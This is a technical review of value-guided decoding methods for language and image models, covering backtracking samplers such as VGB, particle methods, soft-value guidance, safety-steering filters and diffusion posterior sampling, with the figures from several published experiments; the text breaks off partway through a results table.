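
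This doesn't contradict the bound of Golowich and colleagues, who limit the total error at each prefix. Without that limit, inconsistencies of 10 percent per token, all in the same direction, can make an early estimate wrong by a factor of 1.1ᴴ over H tokens, or about 14,000 for 100 tokens. Checking only that neighboring estimates roughly agree therefore doesn't show that particles will correct the remaining errors with little computation.

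Zhu and Lu also analyze a correction that works on one text at a time. The program generates a complete guided text and multiplies the ratios N(p)/Ŵ(p) along it. It then replaces the current text with the new one with probability min(1, new product/old product). As this Metropolis–Hastings step is repeated, the distribution of the current text approaches the target. If ε is about 1/H, the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, whereas their bound on the number of particles grows in proportion to the accuracy itself.

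### A random walk that can erase tokens

Particles never revise a token; they can only die out. The sampler of Rohatgi and colleagues, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), keeps a single text and sometimes deletes its last token. At each step it stays where it is with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves from the current prefix p to a neighbor, chosen in proportion to these weights:

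- Ŵ(p) for deleting the last token
- π_ref(a | p)·Ŵ(p, a) for adding token a

The sampler can only add a token to an empty text and can only delete one from a finished text. It weights additions as ordinary guidance does, so the only real change is the option to delete.

To find the walk's long-run distribution, let S(p) be the sum of the weights at p. For a text in progress S(p) = Ŵ(p) + N(p). Suppose the walk is at each prefix p with a probability proportional to π_ref(p)·S(p). The flow from p to the longer text (p, a) is then

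π_ref(p)·S(p) · ½·π_ref(a | p)·Ŵ(p, a)/S(p) = ½·π_ref(p, a)·Ŵ(p, a)

and the flow back is

π_ref(p, a)·S(p, a) · ½·Ŵ(p, a)/S(p, a) = ½·π_ref(p, a)·Ŵ(p, a)

Between every pair of neighbors, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, a condition called detailed balance, so the distribution does not change from one step to the next. The only weight on a finished text y is Ŵ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), so its long-run probability is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) for any positive intermediate estimates.

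The estimates do change how much time the walk spends on unfinished texts. With exact values, the flow is the same between every pair of adjacent lengths, so the walk is at a finished text 1/(2H) of the time. In the two-token example, this share is 25 percent with exact values and 28 percent with the average-reward estimates, but *aa* makes up half of the finished texts in both cases.

### How long the walk takes

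Rohatgi and colleagues' main theorem assumes exact scores for finished texts and intermediate estimates within a factor of 1 + ε of the true W. After a number of steps of order

H²·(1 + ε)⁴·log(1/δ)

up to further logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). Given that it is, its distribution is within a total variation distance δ of the target. If it stops at an unfinished text, the program runs it again, which brings the total to order H³. Making the walk linger at finished texts lowers this to H².

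The factor H² arises because Ŵ(p) equals N(p) when the values are exact, so whenever the walk moves, it is equally likely to shorten or lengthen an unfinished text. Such a walk needs about H² steps to cover a distance of H. The error factor is raised to the fourth power, rather than to a power that grows with length, which gives 16 for estimates wrong by a factor of 2 and 10,000 for a factor of 10. The small bonus for one letter and the estimate that arrives one token late both distort ordinary guidance, but they are errors of less than a factor of 2 and so slow VGB only a little.

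Sequential Monte Carlo with restarts has a similar guarantee, and it can process its particles in parallel, whereas VGB must take its steps one at a time. Golowich and colleagues show how to match a run of VGB with a run of a particle method, and *Caterpillar of Thoughts* (2026) treats VGB as one member of a broader family of walks that can return to earlier states.

Any particle method that decides which prefixes to keep without using later scores needs more particles as the length of the text, H, grows. Golowich and colleagues prove that when value estimates can be wrong by up to a factor of about 20, the number of particles must grow at least almost as fast as log H.

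### Which kinds of accuracy are enough

A trained network rarely comes with a guarantee for every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result when the averages of Ŵ/W and W/Ŵ, over target prefixes of each length, are at most 1 + ε. It doesn't require exact final scores. After about H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, all but a share δ of the target's probability lies on texts that VGB produces with at least

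δ / (48H(1 + ε)²)

times their target probability. For H = 100, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 this is only 1/192,000, so the output may be far from the target. It still excludes the exponential neglect that ordinary guidance can cause, and a developer who wants one correct answer can draw many outputs and keep the best. Under the same condition on the averages, Golowich and colleagues' bound puts sequential Monte Carlo close to the target itself, but they assume exact final scores.

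Standard regression promises something different, and Rohatgi and colleagues construct counterexamples to three natural substitutes:

- A small average error on the base model's texts is not enough. If the target requires the first half of a text to be all zeros, the base model almost never writes such a prefix, so the estimates after it can be uninformative while barely affecting the average.
- A small absolute error in Ŵ is not enough. Suppose exactly one text of 60 random digits passes. An estimate of zero throughout the first half is wrong by at most 2⁻³⁰, about one part in a billion, but gives the search no direction.
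- A small mean squared error in V̂ is not enough, even under both the base model and the target. The proof covers programs without exact final scores, and Rohatgi and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that programs with them would need too many queries.

If the absolute error is small compared with W at the prompt, adding a margin the size of the error to every estimate satisfies the condition on averages. For a pass-or-fail task, W at the prompt is the base model's success rate. The developer therefore has to know roughly how hard the prompt is.

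Backtracking and resampling also cannot detect an error in the score of a finished text. If the final weights are wrong by at most a factor of κ, the probability that the samplers approach for each text is within a factor of κ² of the intended one.

### Stopping at the first finished text

The theorem does not cover the program that Rohatgi and colleagues ran, which stops at the first finished text and, for large vocabularies, considers 32 sampled tokens at each step instead of all of them. They leave open how much bias the early stop adds.

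The two-token example is small enough to calculate. All the samplers in the table use the average-reward estimate for the first token and the true reward for the second.

| Output | Target | Token-by-token guidance | Two particles | VGB, first finished text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 0.500 | 0.386 | 0.331 | 0.435 |
| *ab* | 0.056 | 0.043 | 0.133 | 0.048 |
| *ba* | 0.222 | 0.286 | 0.268 | 0.258 |
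| *bb* | 0.222 | 0.286 | 0.268 | 0.258 |

After a first *a*, the estimate of 3 is below the average of 5 one token later, so the walk goes back only 3/8 of the time. After a first *b*, it goes back half the time. This difference partly makes up for choosing *a* too rarely at the start, so stopping at the first finished text removes a little under half of guidance's error. With exact values, the walk would go back half the time from either token, and the first finished text would already follow the target.

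## Experiments with value-guided language model decoding

Rohatgi and colleagues left open how much bias VGB gains from stopping at the first finished text, but the question can be partly answered from their experiments. Most experiments on guided language models can't be used this way because nobody can list all possible outputs of a realistic task. Researchers report an average score instead, which does not show how close the model came to the target distribution. The clearest evidence comes from small tasks where an exact check supplies the reward and researchers can compute the target distribution or sample from it.

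### Tasks with a known target

Rohatgi and colleagues compared VGB, which can delete tokens, with ordinary token-by-token guidance. Both samplers used the same trained networks to estimate the value of unfinished texts and an exact check to score finished ones, so the reward contained no error. Any distance from the target therefore came from the value estimates or from shortcuts in the programs, such as VGB's early stop.

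One task was the three-letter example, where a text passes if it contains no *c*. For each text length from 5 to 10 letters, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a small network on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 random texts and then generated passing texts. VGB consistently had the lower KL divergence from the target, and its advantage grew with length. The measured divergences include some sampling noise. With only ten samples for every possible passing text, even a perfect sampler would have shown a divergence of about 0.05.

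Poor values also slow VGB down. With 10,000 training texts, the number of steps VGB took grew roughly with the square of the output length, as the theory predicts. With fewer training texts, the number of steps could grow much faster.

In the parity task, the outcome of each block of digits is hard to predict until its last digit. The experiment compared only the running times of VGB and token-by-token guidance. Both samplers ran until they found a passing text or reached a one-minute limit. VGB was faster once the networks had learned the values at the last digit of each block but not yet at the digit before it, and its advantage grew with the number of blocks. Token-by-token guidance had to start again whenever no continuation could pass.

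The bracket task, from Botta and colleagues, uses a language model trained on strings of correctly nested round and square brackets. Four fifths of the brackets in its training data were square. Rohatgi and colleagues gave the model 12 prefixes with unusually many round brackets, which it completed correctly 1 to 10 percent of the time. They compared where each sampler placed its opening brackets with where they appeared in 10,000 correct completions from the base model. The error averaged 0.39 for token-by-token guidance and 0.25 for VGB, and VGB's was lower on all 12 prefixes.

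The practical gain was small at this length. VGB took 416 steps on average, while drawing complete texts from the base model until one passed took 604 but introduced no bias. A faster version of VGB, which tends to keep moving in the same direction, was no closer to the target than token-by-token guidance.

In the Python task, the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The value network had only eight hidden units and read the language model's internal activations. Rohatgi and colleagues compared the lengths of the lists in 1,000 valid test cases with those from the target. The error was 69.8 for VGB and 92.2 for token-by-token guidance, with standard errors of 8.0 and 6.6. The difference is a little over two standard errors, so it could be partly chance. The two samplers did about equally well on the types of object in the lists and on the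 share of distinct test cases. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that some lengths are harder to generate than others, which would bias a sampler that cannot go back.

### A grammar rule as a value estimate

Programs that must produce valid code or data often use locally constrained decoding, with a grammar as the constraint. The grammar serves as a very weak value estimate, because it gives every permitted prefix the same score. Rohatgi and colleagues cite several earlier works that describe the resulting bias, including *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (2024) by Park and colleagues.

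The size of the bias depends on the rule. In an example from Botta and colleagues, a text of binary digits must contain at least one 0. The total variation distance from the target is 0.11 for three digits and 0.001 for ten, because the one text that the sampler produces too often becomes rare in longer texts. The bias is much larger when permitted texts differ widely in how often the rule removes likely tokens during sampling.

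In one such case, avoiding the letter "e", Rohatgi and colleagues generated 1,000 sentences with locally constrained decoding and 1,000 with VGB for each of several backtracking settings. Over a broad range of settings, GPT-4o-mini rated the VGB sentences as more coherent, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities. Both measures favor ordinary-sounding text, so a sampler could do well on them by repeating a few safe sentences. Neither measures distance from the target distribution, and a direct comparison would have taken a lot of computation because the base model would need about 1.7 million attempts to produce 1,000 passing sentences.

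### When more search narrows the output

A common way to use a value network is to sample several candidates for the next token or block of tokens and keep the one with the highest estimated value. Rohatgi and colleagues tried this on one bracket opening, drawing 3,000 completions with each method. This time a trained network also scored the finished texts, so its errors in those scores could affect the result too. An exact check then counted the correct completions.

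| Method | Candidates per token | Correct | Distinct correct texts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 2.8% | 43 | 17 |
| Token-by-token guidance | all | 58.0% | 132 | 17 |
| Keep the best candidate | 2 | 38.1% | 109 | 34 |
| Keep the best candidate | 4 | 86.8% | 79 | 68 |
| Keep the best candidate | 8 | 97.5% | 18 | 136 |
| Keep the best candidate | 16 | 96.4% | 3 | 272 |
| Keep the best candidate | 32 | 92.6% | 1 | 544 |
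| VGB | all | 93.2% | 137 | 393 |

Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to eight, then fell slightly. Variety fell far more than accuracy. With 32 candidates, all of the nearly 2,800 correct completions were the same text. Accuracy alone would show little difference between that sampler and VGB, which found 137 different correct texts.

The fall in accuracy comes from errors in the value estimates, not from the grading, which used an exact check. It probably happens because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include one that the network overrates, as when Q-learning takes the maximum of noisy estimates.

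Even when every value is exact, keeping only the highest-value prefixes can reduce variety, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that it can also find worse texts than sampling does. Suppose a model writes 20 random binary digits. Every text that starts with 1 has a reward of 1/512. A text that starts with 0 has a reward of 1 if its last ten digits are all 0, and 0 otherwise, so the average reward after a first 0 is 1/1,024. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes therefore drops every prefix that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling texts in proportion to their base-model probability times their reward finds the reward of 1 a third of the time.

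As in the two-branch example, the estimate assumes that the base model will make the later choices.

### Average reward against soft value in mathematics

Zhou and colleagues compared their method, Q♯, which guides a model by soft value, with controlled decoding, which guides it by average reward. They tested both on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a set of harder competition problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model to introduce errors. A 1-billion-parameter value network guided 8-billion-parameter base models.

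| Task and base model | Unguided accuracy | Controlled decoding | Q♯ | KL, controlled decoding | KL, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1% | 77.8% | 78.4% | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9% | 45.3% | 46.7% | 26.8 | 8.69 |

The accuracies are close. The MATH test used 500 problems with one answer each, so the 1.4-point gap in the last row is seven problems. The KL divergences are much further apart. A divergence of 8.69 means that a typical answer is about 6,000 times as likely under the guided model as under the base model. At 26.8, it is about 400 billion times as likely. The two guided models therefore solve similar numbers of problems but have very different distributions of text, a difference that accuracy doesn't measure.

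Neither method appears to have come near the target distribution. Zhou and colleagues used β = 0.1, at which exact soft-value guidance would raise the base model's chance of solving a problem from 1 percent to 99.6 percent. The most common of eight unguided Llama 3 answers was correct on 85.8 percent of the GSM8K problems, so the base model can solve at least that many some of the time. The target's accuracy should therefore be well above 78.4 percent.

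A rougher check is to estimate the penalized objective J from the first row of the table, as accuracy minus 0.1 times the KL divergence. This gives 0.52 for Q♯, 0.14 for controlled decoding and 0.69 for the unguided model. By this measure, Q♯ is closer to the target than controlled decoding, but both are further from it than the unguided model. These values are approximate because the accuracy tests also sharpened the token probabilities and cut off unlikely tokens, steps that J does not include.

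Small errors in the value network could account for much of this divergence, and they affect the two formulas differently. Let p be the network's estimate of the probability that the base model will finish correctly. Controlled decoding weights a token by exp(p/β), while Q♯ uses 1 + p·(exp(1/β) − 1), which is nearly proportional to p when β is small. At β = 0.1 and p = 0.7, an error of 0.01 in p changes the controlled decoding weight by about 10 percent and the Q♯ weight by 1.4 percent. At this β, the same error changes the Q♯ weight more when p is below about 0.1.

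This would also explain why, when Zhou and colleagues strengthened the guidance on GSM8K, the KL divergence of controlled decoding rose steeply and its accuracy fell below that of the unguided model, while Q♯ remained stable. As β approaches zero, Q♯'s relative weights approach the ratios between the estimated probabilities, but those of controlled decoding grow without limit, and so does the effect of any error in p.

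The comparison may not isolate the effect of the two formulas, because the published methods differ in two other ways. Controlled decoding learns from a fixed set of texts written by the base model, whereas Q♯ adds a second round of training on texts that the guided model began. Controlled decoding fits its network with squared error, while Q♯ fits the probability of success directly.

Zhou and colleagues measured both changes on validation problems while keeping the soft-value formula. Replacing squared error raised accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2.0 on MATH, and the second round of training added 1.2 and 1.1. On each benchmark, the two gains together exceed the gap between Q♯ and controlled decoding on the test problems. None of these ablations changes only the value formula. Testing that change alone would take little extra work, since the same network could supply both kinds of guidance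 here.

Zhou and colleagues also used their value network to choose the best of eight finished answers. On GSM8K with Llama 3, the chosen answer was correct 85.9 percent of the time when the answers were unguided and 86.0 percent when Q♯ had guided them. On MATH with Llama 3.1, both figures were 54.0 percent. Guidance had improved single answers, but it made almost no difference here. The network seems to be more useful for judging finished answers, where it does not have to predict how the text will continue, though this requires generating eight answers instead of one.

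### A shortcut that guidance repaired

In one experiment by Zhou and colleagues, both kinds of guidance succeeded almost completely. The task uses a star graph, in which several paths of equal length lead outward from a central node. The model receives a list of edges, the start and the goal, and must write the path between them. Ordinary pretraining teaches it the shortcut of picking the first node at random and following that path to its end, so with five paths it is right one time in five.

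Zhou and colleagues tried to correct this with further training on 200,000 new graphs. Accuracy stayed at or below the level of the shortcut with REINFORCE, which rewards the model's own correct attempts, and with RPO, which trains the model to prefer the correct path to an incorrect one. DPO, a method related to RPO, often made both paths less likely, and its accuracy fell to zero. Guidance by a separate value network reached nearly perfect accuracy with either value formula. Zhou and colleagues think the trained models failed because the shortcut is hard to unlearn once a model has acquired it, a problem that a separate network doesn't have.

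The reward is exact here too, but the task is no use for comparing the two value formulas. The base model almost always reaches the goal after the correct first node and never does after any other. The average reward and the soft value therefore both favor the correct node by a wide margin, so moderate errors in the network don't change the choice either.

### Reward models that score unfinished text

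Earlier methods often did not train a value network. ARGS (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies a reward model to unfinished text. At each step it takes the most likely next tokens, adds a multiple of the reward model's score to each token's probability, and picks the token with the highest sum. Rashid and colleagues objected that training a reward model on complete answers does not determine its scores for unfinished ones, and Nikulkov later found that reward models score half-finished answers with close to chance accuracy.

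In *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ARGS with recent reward models. They also tested their own value models and Transfer Q\*, which writes several more tokens before scoring each candidate. The table shows average scores from a separate reward model on 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions. Higher scores are better.

| Base model and test | No guidance | ARGS | Transfer Q\* | Value model, each prefix fitted | Value model, average fitted |
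|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | −6.47 | −3.51 | −4.52 | 12.99 | 16.25 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, harmful requests | −21.17 | −17.34 | −18.38 | −6.37 | −3.78 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 1.81 | −9.57 | −2.94 | 3.13 | 5.53 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general instructions | −17.96 | −18.05 | −18.72 | −12.43 | −8.52 |

ARGS and Transfer Q\* improved answers to harmful requests but made answers to general instructions worse than they were without guidance. This fits the objection by Rashid and colleagues, but it does not separate value error from reward error, because with Qwen3-1.7B, ARGS used a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model, while the trained value models learned from the scores of an 8-billion-parameter one. The grading model came from the same series as those reward models, so it may share some of their mistakes.

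The last two columns differ only in how Hu and colleagues trained the value model. The usual method fits the prediction for every prefix to the reward of the finished answer. They argue that this is wrong because a prefix can lead to many different answers, but with enough data the least-squares optimum is the average reward over those answers, which is what the method is meant to learn.

Their alternative requires only that the predictions over an answer's prefixes average to the reward, which does not determine the individual values. In the two-token example, a network could give both first tokens a score of zero and each finished text twice its reward. It would fit the training data perfectly but provide no guidance at the first token.

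The alternative nevertheless did better in all four tests. Hu and colleagues found that the usual method produced almost the same value at every position, while the values from their method changed in response to damaged passages in a text. Guidance depends on differences in value between candidates, so one network can guide better than another even if it predicts reward less accurately. Both value models also learned from existing collections of answers, not from completions by the model they guided, so neither estimates that model's own value function.

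### Guiding only some of the tokens

Guidance at every token gives the value network many chances to cause harm. Hu and colleagues therefore apply it only where the base model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the next-token probabilities,

E = −Σ P(token)·log P(token)

which is near zero when one token is almost certain and large when many are plausible. If E exceeds a threshold, the program applies the value estimate, and otherwise it samples from the base model. This rule worked better than choosing tokens at random, by their position in the answer or by the model's attention patterns. Guiding 20 to 80 percent of the tokens gave the best balance of reward and computation. With Qwen3 base models, 20 percent was sometimes enough to match the versions that their developer had trained to follow instructions.

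The implied reward suggests why guiding fewer tokens can help. Unguided tokens add nothing to the sum of errors, so there are fewer opportunities for distortion. The sampler also loses any accurate guidance at those tokens, but this matters little where the base model has only one plausible continuation. The experiments do not test this explanation directly, because they measure success with a reward model and have no target distribution for comparison.

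*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* uses the value itself to decide when to intervene. The program rejects a token if the estimated probability of a safe answer falls below a threshold c, and otherwise leaves the base model's choice alone. If the values are exact and the base model answers a prompt safely with probability p, the share of its safe answers that the filter would interrupt is at most

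[c/(1 − c)]·[(1 − p)/p]

For p = 0.84 and c = 0.1, this is about 2 percent. The proof uses the ratio (1 − V)/V, where V is the value at the current token. Among answers that end safely, the average of this ratio stays constant from one token to the next, so the ratio rarely climbs to many times its starting level. This may not hold for estimated values, so the developer sets the threshold by testing it on safe answers held back from training. The measured rate of unnecessary interventions closely followed the chosen level.

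In the experiments, the filter, ARGS and controlled decoding all used the same value network, so the differences between them came from the decoding rule. At a given level of safety, the filter's answers stayed closest to those of the base model. But the same language model labeled the training answers as safe or unsafe and graded the final answers. If it consistently mistakes some unsafe answers for safe ones, the safety scores would contain the same error.

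The paper also tests the effect of value error directly by adding random noise to the value estimates while keeping the reward and everything else the same. The table shows the share of harmless answers without noise and with noise twice as large as the estimates' normal variation within an answer.

| Dataset | Filter, no noise | Filter, noise | Controlled decoding, no noise | Controlled decoding, noise |
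|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5% | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| BeaverTails | 92.5% | 89.5% | 88.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better than controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons across all noise levels, which the paper presents as evidence that the filter is robust. But the filter was already ahead on all three datasets without noise, and on two of them it lost more from the noise than controlled decoding did. The standard errors are about two points, so most of these changes could be due to chance.

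Controlled decoding also used very weak guidance. At the chosen setting, a token's weight was exp(0.2·V), which varies by at most 22 percent as V goes from 0 to 1, so the guidance had little effect for noise to distort. The theory predicts much greater damage under strong guidance, which this experiment does not test. The noise was also random at every step, whereas a trained network can repeat the same mistake, like the small bonus for one letter that greatly changed a long text.

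## Experiments with guided and fine-tuned image models

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Chung and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a popular way to restore damaged images. The user has a measurement y, such as a blurred or shrunken copy of the original, and knows the function f that produced it. The reward of a finished image is the log-probability of y given that image, and β is 1. The target distribution, which statisticians call the posterior, favors images that are both plausible under the base model and consistent with y.

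### Scoring the average of all possible images

The exact soft value of a noisy image is the log of the average probability of y over all the finished images that could still come out of it. DPS averages the finished images first and then scores that one average image. This is cheap, because a denoising network trained with squared error already predicts the average in a single step. After each ordinary denoising step, the program changes the noisy image by

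−ζ·∇‖f(average image) − y‖

where the double bars measure distance and ζ is a strength that the developer sets by hand.

The average of several good images may not be good. For example, averaging two sharp images gives a blurred double exposure. Suppose a noisy state can end at −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the reward is x². Both outcomes have a reward of 1, so the soft value is 1, but their average is 0, which has a reward of 0. Using the reward of the average as the value estimate is therefore too low by 1. With a reward of −x², the same estimate is too high by 1. The error shrinks towards the end of generation, when few different images are still possible.

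The score of a distribution is the gradient of its log-probability, which points towards more probable images. Exact guidance adds the gradient of the soft value to the base model's score, which gives the target's score. Xu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, tested whether DPS comes close to the target's score. They shrank 512 × 512-pixel photographs eightfold and restored them with the image model Stable Diffusion 2.0. For the correct score, they used StableSR, a network trained to enlarge images.

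In most cases DPS moved the base model's score further from StableSR's, whereas accurate guidance would have moved it closer. The guided score was slightly closer than the unguided one only at the weakest setting, ζ = 0.05, and only during the noisier half of the process. That setting restored images badly. The best restorations came from ζ = 4.8, where the error was much larger than with no guidance. The error plot uses one photograph, and StableSR is itself a trained approximation. As a check, Xu and colleagues trained a second network of a different design, and its score was much closer to StableSR's.

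A second test used the fact that the score of any distribution averages to zero over that distribution. Over 1,000 samples at the first and noisiest step, the absolute value of the average score was about 0.4 for both the base model and StableSR, but 5.9 for DPS at ζ = 4.8. At that step the noisy image contains almost no information about the finished one, so exact guidance would be close to zero.

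DPS also produced much less variety than StableSR. Across 50 restorations of one photograph, the standard deviation of a pixel averaged 0.045 with DPS and 0.394 with StableSR. The paper gives the same figure, 0.3939, for StableSR's average score, so one of the two may be a copying error, but the sample images also vary much less with DPS.

### Sampling or searching

Xu and colleagues conclude that DPS acts more like a search for the most probable image than a sampler. They cannot derive this from the DPS formula, but they derive the same result for a related method under extra assumptions.

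Scoring the average outcome may also contribute to the low variety. In the Gaussian calculations, it makes the guidance too strong, so the outputs are too similar but are not centered at the most probable point.

If DPS is a search, a more thorough search should improve it. DMAP takes several gradient steps after each denoising step. After each gradient step, it moves the result so that it is as far from the predicted average as a random denoising step would normally land. A second improvement starts each search from a better guess, which comes from a small add-on network trained on 100 images for eight hours on one processor. The table shows results for the eightfold enlargement. PSNR measures closeness to the original photograph (higher is better), and FID measures how far a set of generated images is from a reference set (lower is better).

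| Method | Seconds per image | PSNR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | 162 | 22.3 | 58.5 |
| DMAP, similar running time | 172 | 23.4 | 44.4 |
| DMAP, full | 517 | 23.5 | 39.6 |
| Add-on network alone | 64 | 16.5 | 85.6 |
| DPS with add-on network | 214 | 23.0 | 44.6 |
| Full DMAP with add-on network | 631 | 23.6 | 39.6 |

(Times with the add-on network include 28 seconds for its training, spread over 1,000 images.)

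Both changes produced better restorations, but the improvement is weaker evidence about what DPS was doing before. Neither measure checks whether repeated restorations of one image vary as much as they should, and a better starting guess would help under either interpretation.

Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025), in *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, compared the variety of the algorithms' samples with that of accurate posterior samples. A slower method could produce these accurate samples because they replaced images with signals of 64 numbers, built by adding up random jumps. They tested four tasks, including removing blur and filling in missing values, with six distributions of jumps.

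For each measurement, the test ranked 50 samples by their exact probability density and checked whether the true signal was at least as probable as the 45th. For an accurate sampler this should happen 90 percent of the time, and the reference method achieved 86 to 92 percent. With Gaussian jumps, DPS achieved 0 percent on all four tasks, so its samples were bunched too closely around the most probable signals. Yet the squared error of their average was only about 3 percent above the minimum. As in the Gaussian calculations, a guidance strength that gets the average nearly right can leave the spread wrong.

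Coverage stayed at 0 percent when Zach and colleagues replaced the trained denoising network with a nearly exact calculation, so errors in the base model did not cause the poor coverage. However, they had tuned ζ to minimize the error of the average, and a different setting might have given better coverage. DPnP, which uses one randomly drawn outcome instead of the average, achieved 12 to 67 percent in the same tests with the nearly exact denoiser.

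The results for other signals do not fit the idea of a search. When some jumps were exactly zero, DPS had 100 percent coverage, which is also wrong, because its samples were less probable than the true signal. When very large jumps were common, even the average failed. Its typical squared error when filling in missing values was about 200 times the minimum.

Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, approximate the posterior with a finite set of training examples, which lets them examine the intermediate steps as well as the final result. They also found errors in both directions: depending on ζ, DPS gives the measurement too much or too little weight relative to the base model at those steps. The resulting images can be plausible but contradict the measurement, or match the measurement but be implausible. Related methods that replace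 the possible images with a Gaussian distribution, instead of a single average, tend to settle on one cluster of images too early. Both problems can occur when the base model's outputs form several clusters, even if the measurement is simple and there is only one correct answer.

A search for the most probable image is therefore a fair description of DPS at some settings, but not of the shortcut in general.

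### What guidance removed from FLUX.1 images

Dandapanthula and Boffi compared their damping schedule with naive guidance, which uses one sample per step and no damping, on the 12-billion-parameter image model FLUX.1. They used three rewards. The first was the brightness inside a circle at the top right minus the brightness elsewhere, the second was the amount of blue minus the amounts of red and green, and the third was ImageReward, a network trained on human preferences.

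The table describes the results and gives the strength λ of the naive guidance. The last column gives the damped strength at the start of generation, calculated from the published settings.

| Reward and subject | Naive guidance | Damped guidance | Naive λ | Damped λ at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, welder | Welder disappears | Welder stays | 100 | 33 |
| Blueness, artist by candlelight | Artist or candles disappear | Artist and warm light stay | 50 | 33 |
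| Blueness, fox in a sweater | Orange fur washed out | Fur orange, sweater and background blue | 100 | 33 |
| ImageReward, archaeologist with a brush | Unnatural scene or no brush | Brush visible | 100 | 18 |
| ImageReward, market | Bright lamps, dull surroundings | More even light and color | 50 | 67 |
| ImageReward, miner above and below ground | Split scene missing | Split scene kept | 100 | 33 |

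None of the first three rewards includes a term for the subject, so removing the welder is an efficient way to brighten the circle. Samples from the target distribution would be less likely to lose the welder, because the base model rarely omits one when the prompt includes it. In the archaeologist example, the unguided images had similar faults, so damping improved on the base model instead of restoring something that guidance had removed.

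This evidence is mostly qualitative. Each condition had four images, and nobody measured their distance from the target distribution. The settings also make it hard to tell whether the results depended on how λ changed over time or only on its overall size. The program rescaled every gradient to the same length, so λ effectively set the strength of the guidance. For the welder, artist, fox and miner, the damped λ starts at 33 and reaches only 37 by the time generation is four fifths complete, so a constant λ of about 35 would be nearly the same for most of the process. The paper includes weaker constant guidance, at 30 for the artist and 50 for the other three. For the market, damped guidance was stronger than naive guidance throughout, so weaker guidance cannot explain that improvement.

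The one FLUX.1 experiment with numerical results used a prompt describing a diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE". The reward came from a model that estimated the probability that the sign was clearly readable. Over 20 images per condition, this probability averaged 0.78 without guidance, 0.63 with naive guidance and 0.83 with damping. Naive guidance therefore lowered the reward it was meant to raise. Damping clearly did better than naive guidance, but its lead over no guidance was within the margin of error. When the program kept the best of 16 images, all the methods scored between 0.90 and 0.91.

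### VGG-Flow and a value that starts from a guess

DPS never corrects its one-step guess. *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment* (Liu, Xiao et al., 2025) presents VGG-Flow, which starts from a similar guess and learns a correction while fine-tuning the image model.

It applies to flow models that add no noise during generation. With v as the model's velocity, training maximizes the average, over starting noises, of

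r(x₁) − (β/2)·∫‖v(x_t, t) − v_base(x_t, t)‖² dt

The integral charges the model for every departure from the base velocity. (Liu and colleagues write λ for the weight β and treat the value as a cost, which reverses some signs.)

The value V(x, t) is the highest reward, minus the remaining charge, that the model can still achieve from x. During a short time dt, an extra velocity u raises the value by ∇V·u·dt and costs (β/2)‖u‖²·dt. The best choice is u = ∇V/β, so the method needs only the gradient of the value, written g. It builds g from two parts:

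g(x, t) = η_t·∇r(x̂₁) + ν(x, t), with x̂₁ = x + (1 − t)·v(x, t)

The predicted image x̂₁ is where the path would end if the velocity stayed constant. The first part of g is hand-made: it is the reward gradient at that prediction, computed with v held fixed. It is scaled by η_t, which is t² by default, so it is weak at small t, when a straight-line prediction is least reliable. At t = 1 the prediction is the image itself, and the hand-made part is exact. The second part, ν, is a neural network whose output starts near zero, so g comes almost entirely from the hand-made part at the start of training.

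Two losses alternate during training. The first updates the correction ν and has two terms. One is the squared error in the equation that a true value gradient satisfies along the model's paths:

∂g/∂t + (∇g)ᵀ(v_base + g/β) + (∇v_base)ᵀg = 0

This is a form of bootstrapping. The other term requires g to equal the real reward gradient ∇r at the finished image. If both errors were zero everywhere, g would be exact and the hand-made part would have no lasting influence, because ν would have cancelled that part's error.

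The second loss updates the image model by moving its extra velocity towards the current estimate:

‖(v − v_base) − g/β‖²

The design resembles initializing a Q-learning table with a guess. That initialization is equivalent to potential-based shaping in a table, but the equivalence does not hold here because neural networks store both the correction and the velocity.

### Results after 400 updates

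Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with three rewards trained on human judgments of images. Each run had 400 updates with 32 generated images per update, and they repeated it with three random seeds. They measured diversity by how much the images in a batch differed in a vision network's features. FID here compares the fine-tuned model's images with the base model's for the same prompt. Even the base model's FID is above zero because small sets of images differ by chance.

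The table shows two of the rewards, Aesthetic Score and PickScore. ReFL and DRaFT increase the reward directly, with no penalty for moving away from the base model. Adjoint Matching, from Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, adds noise so that it can optimize for the KL-regularized target.

| Method | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | FID | PickScore reward | Diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
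| Base model | 5.99 | 23.1 | 212 | 21.81 | 27.8 | 589 |
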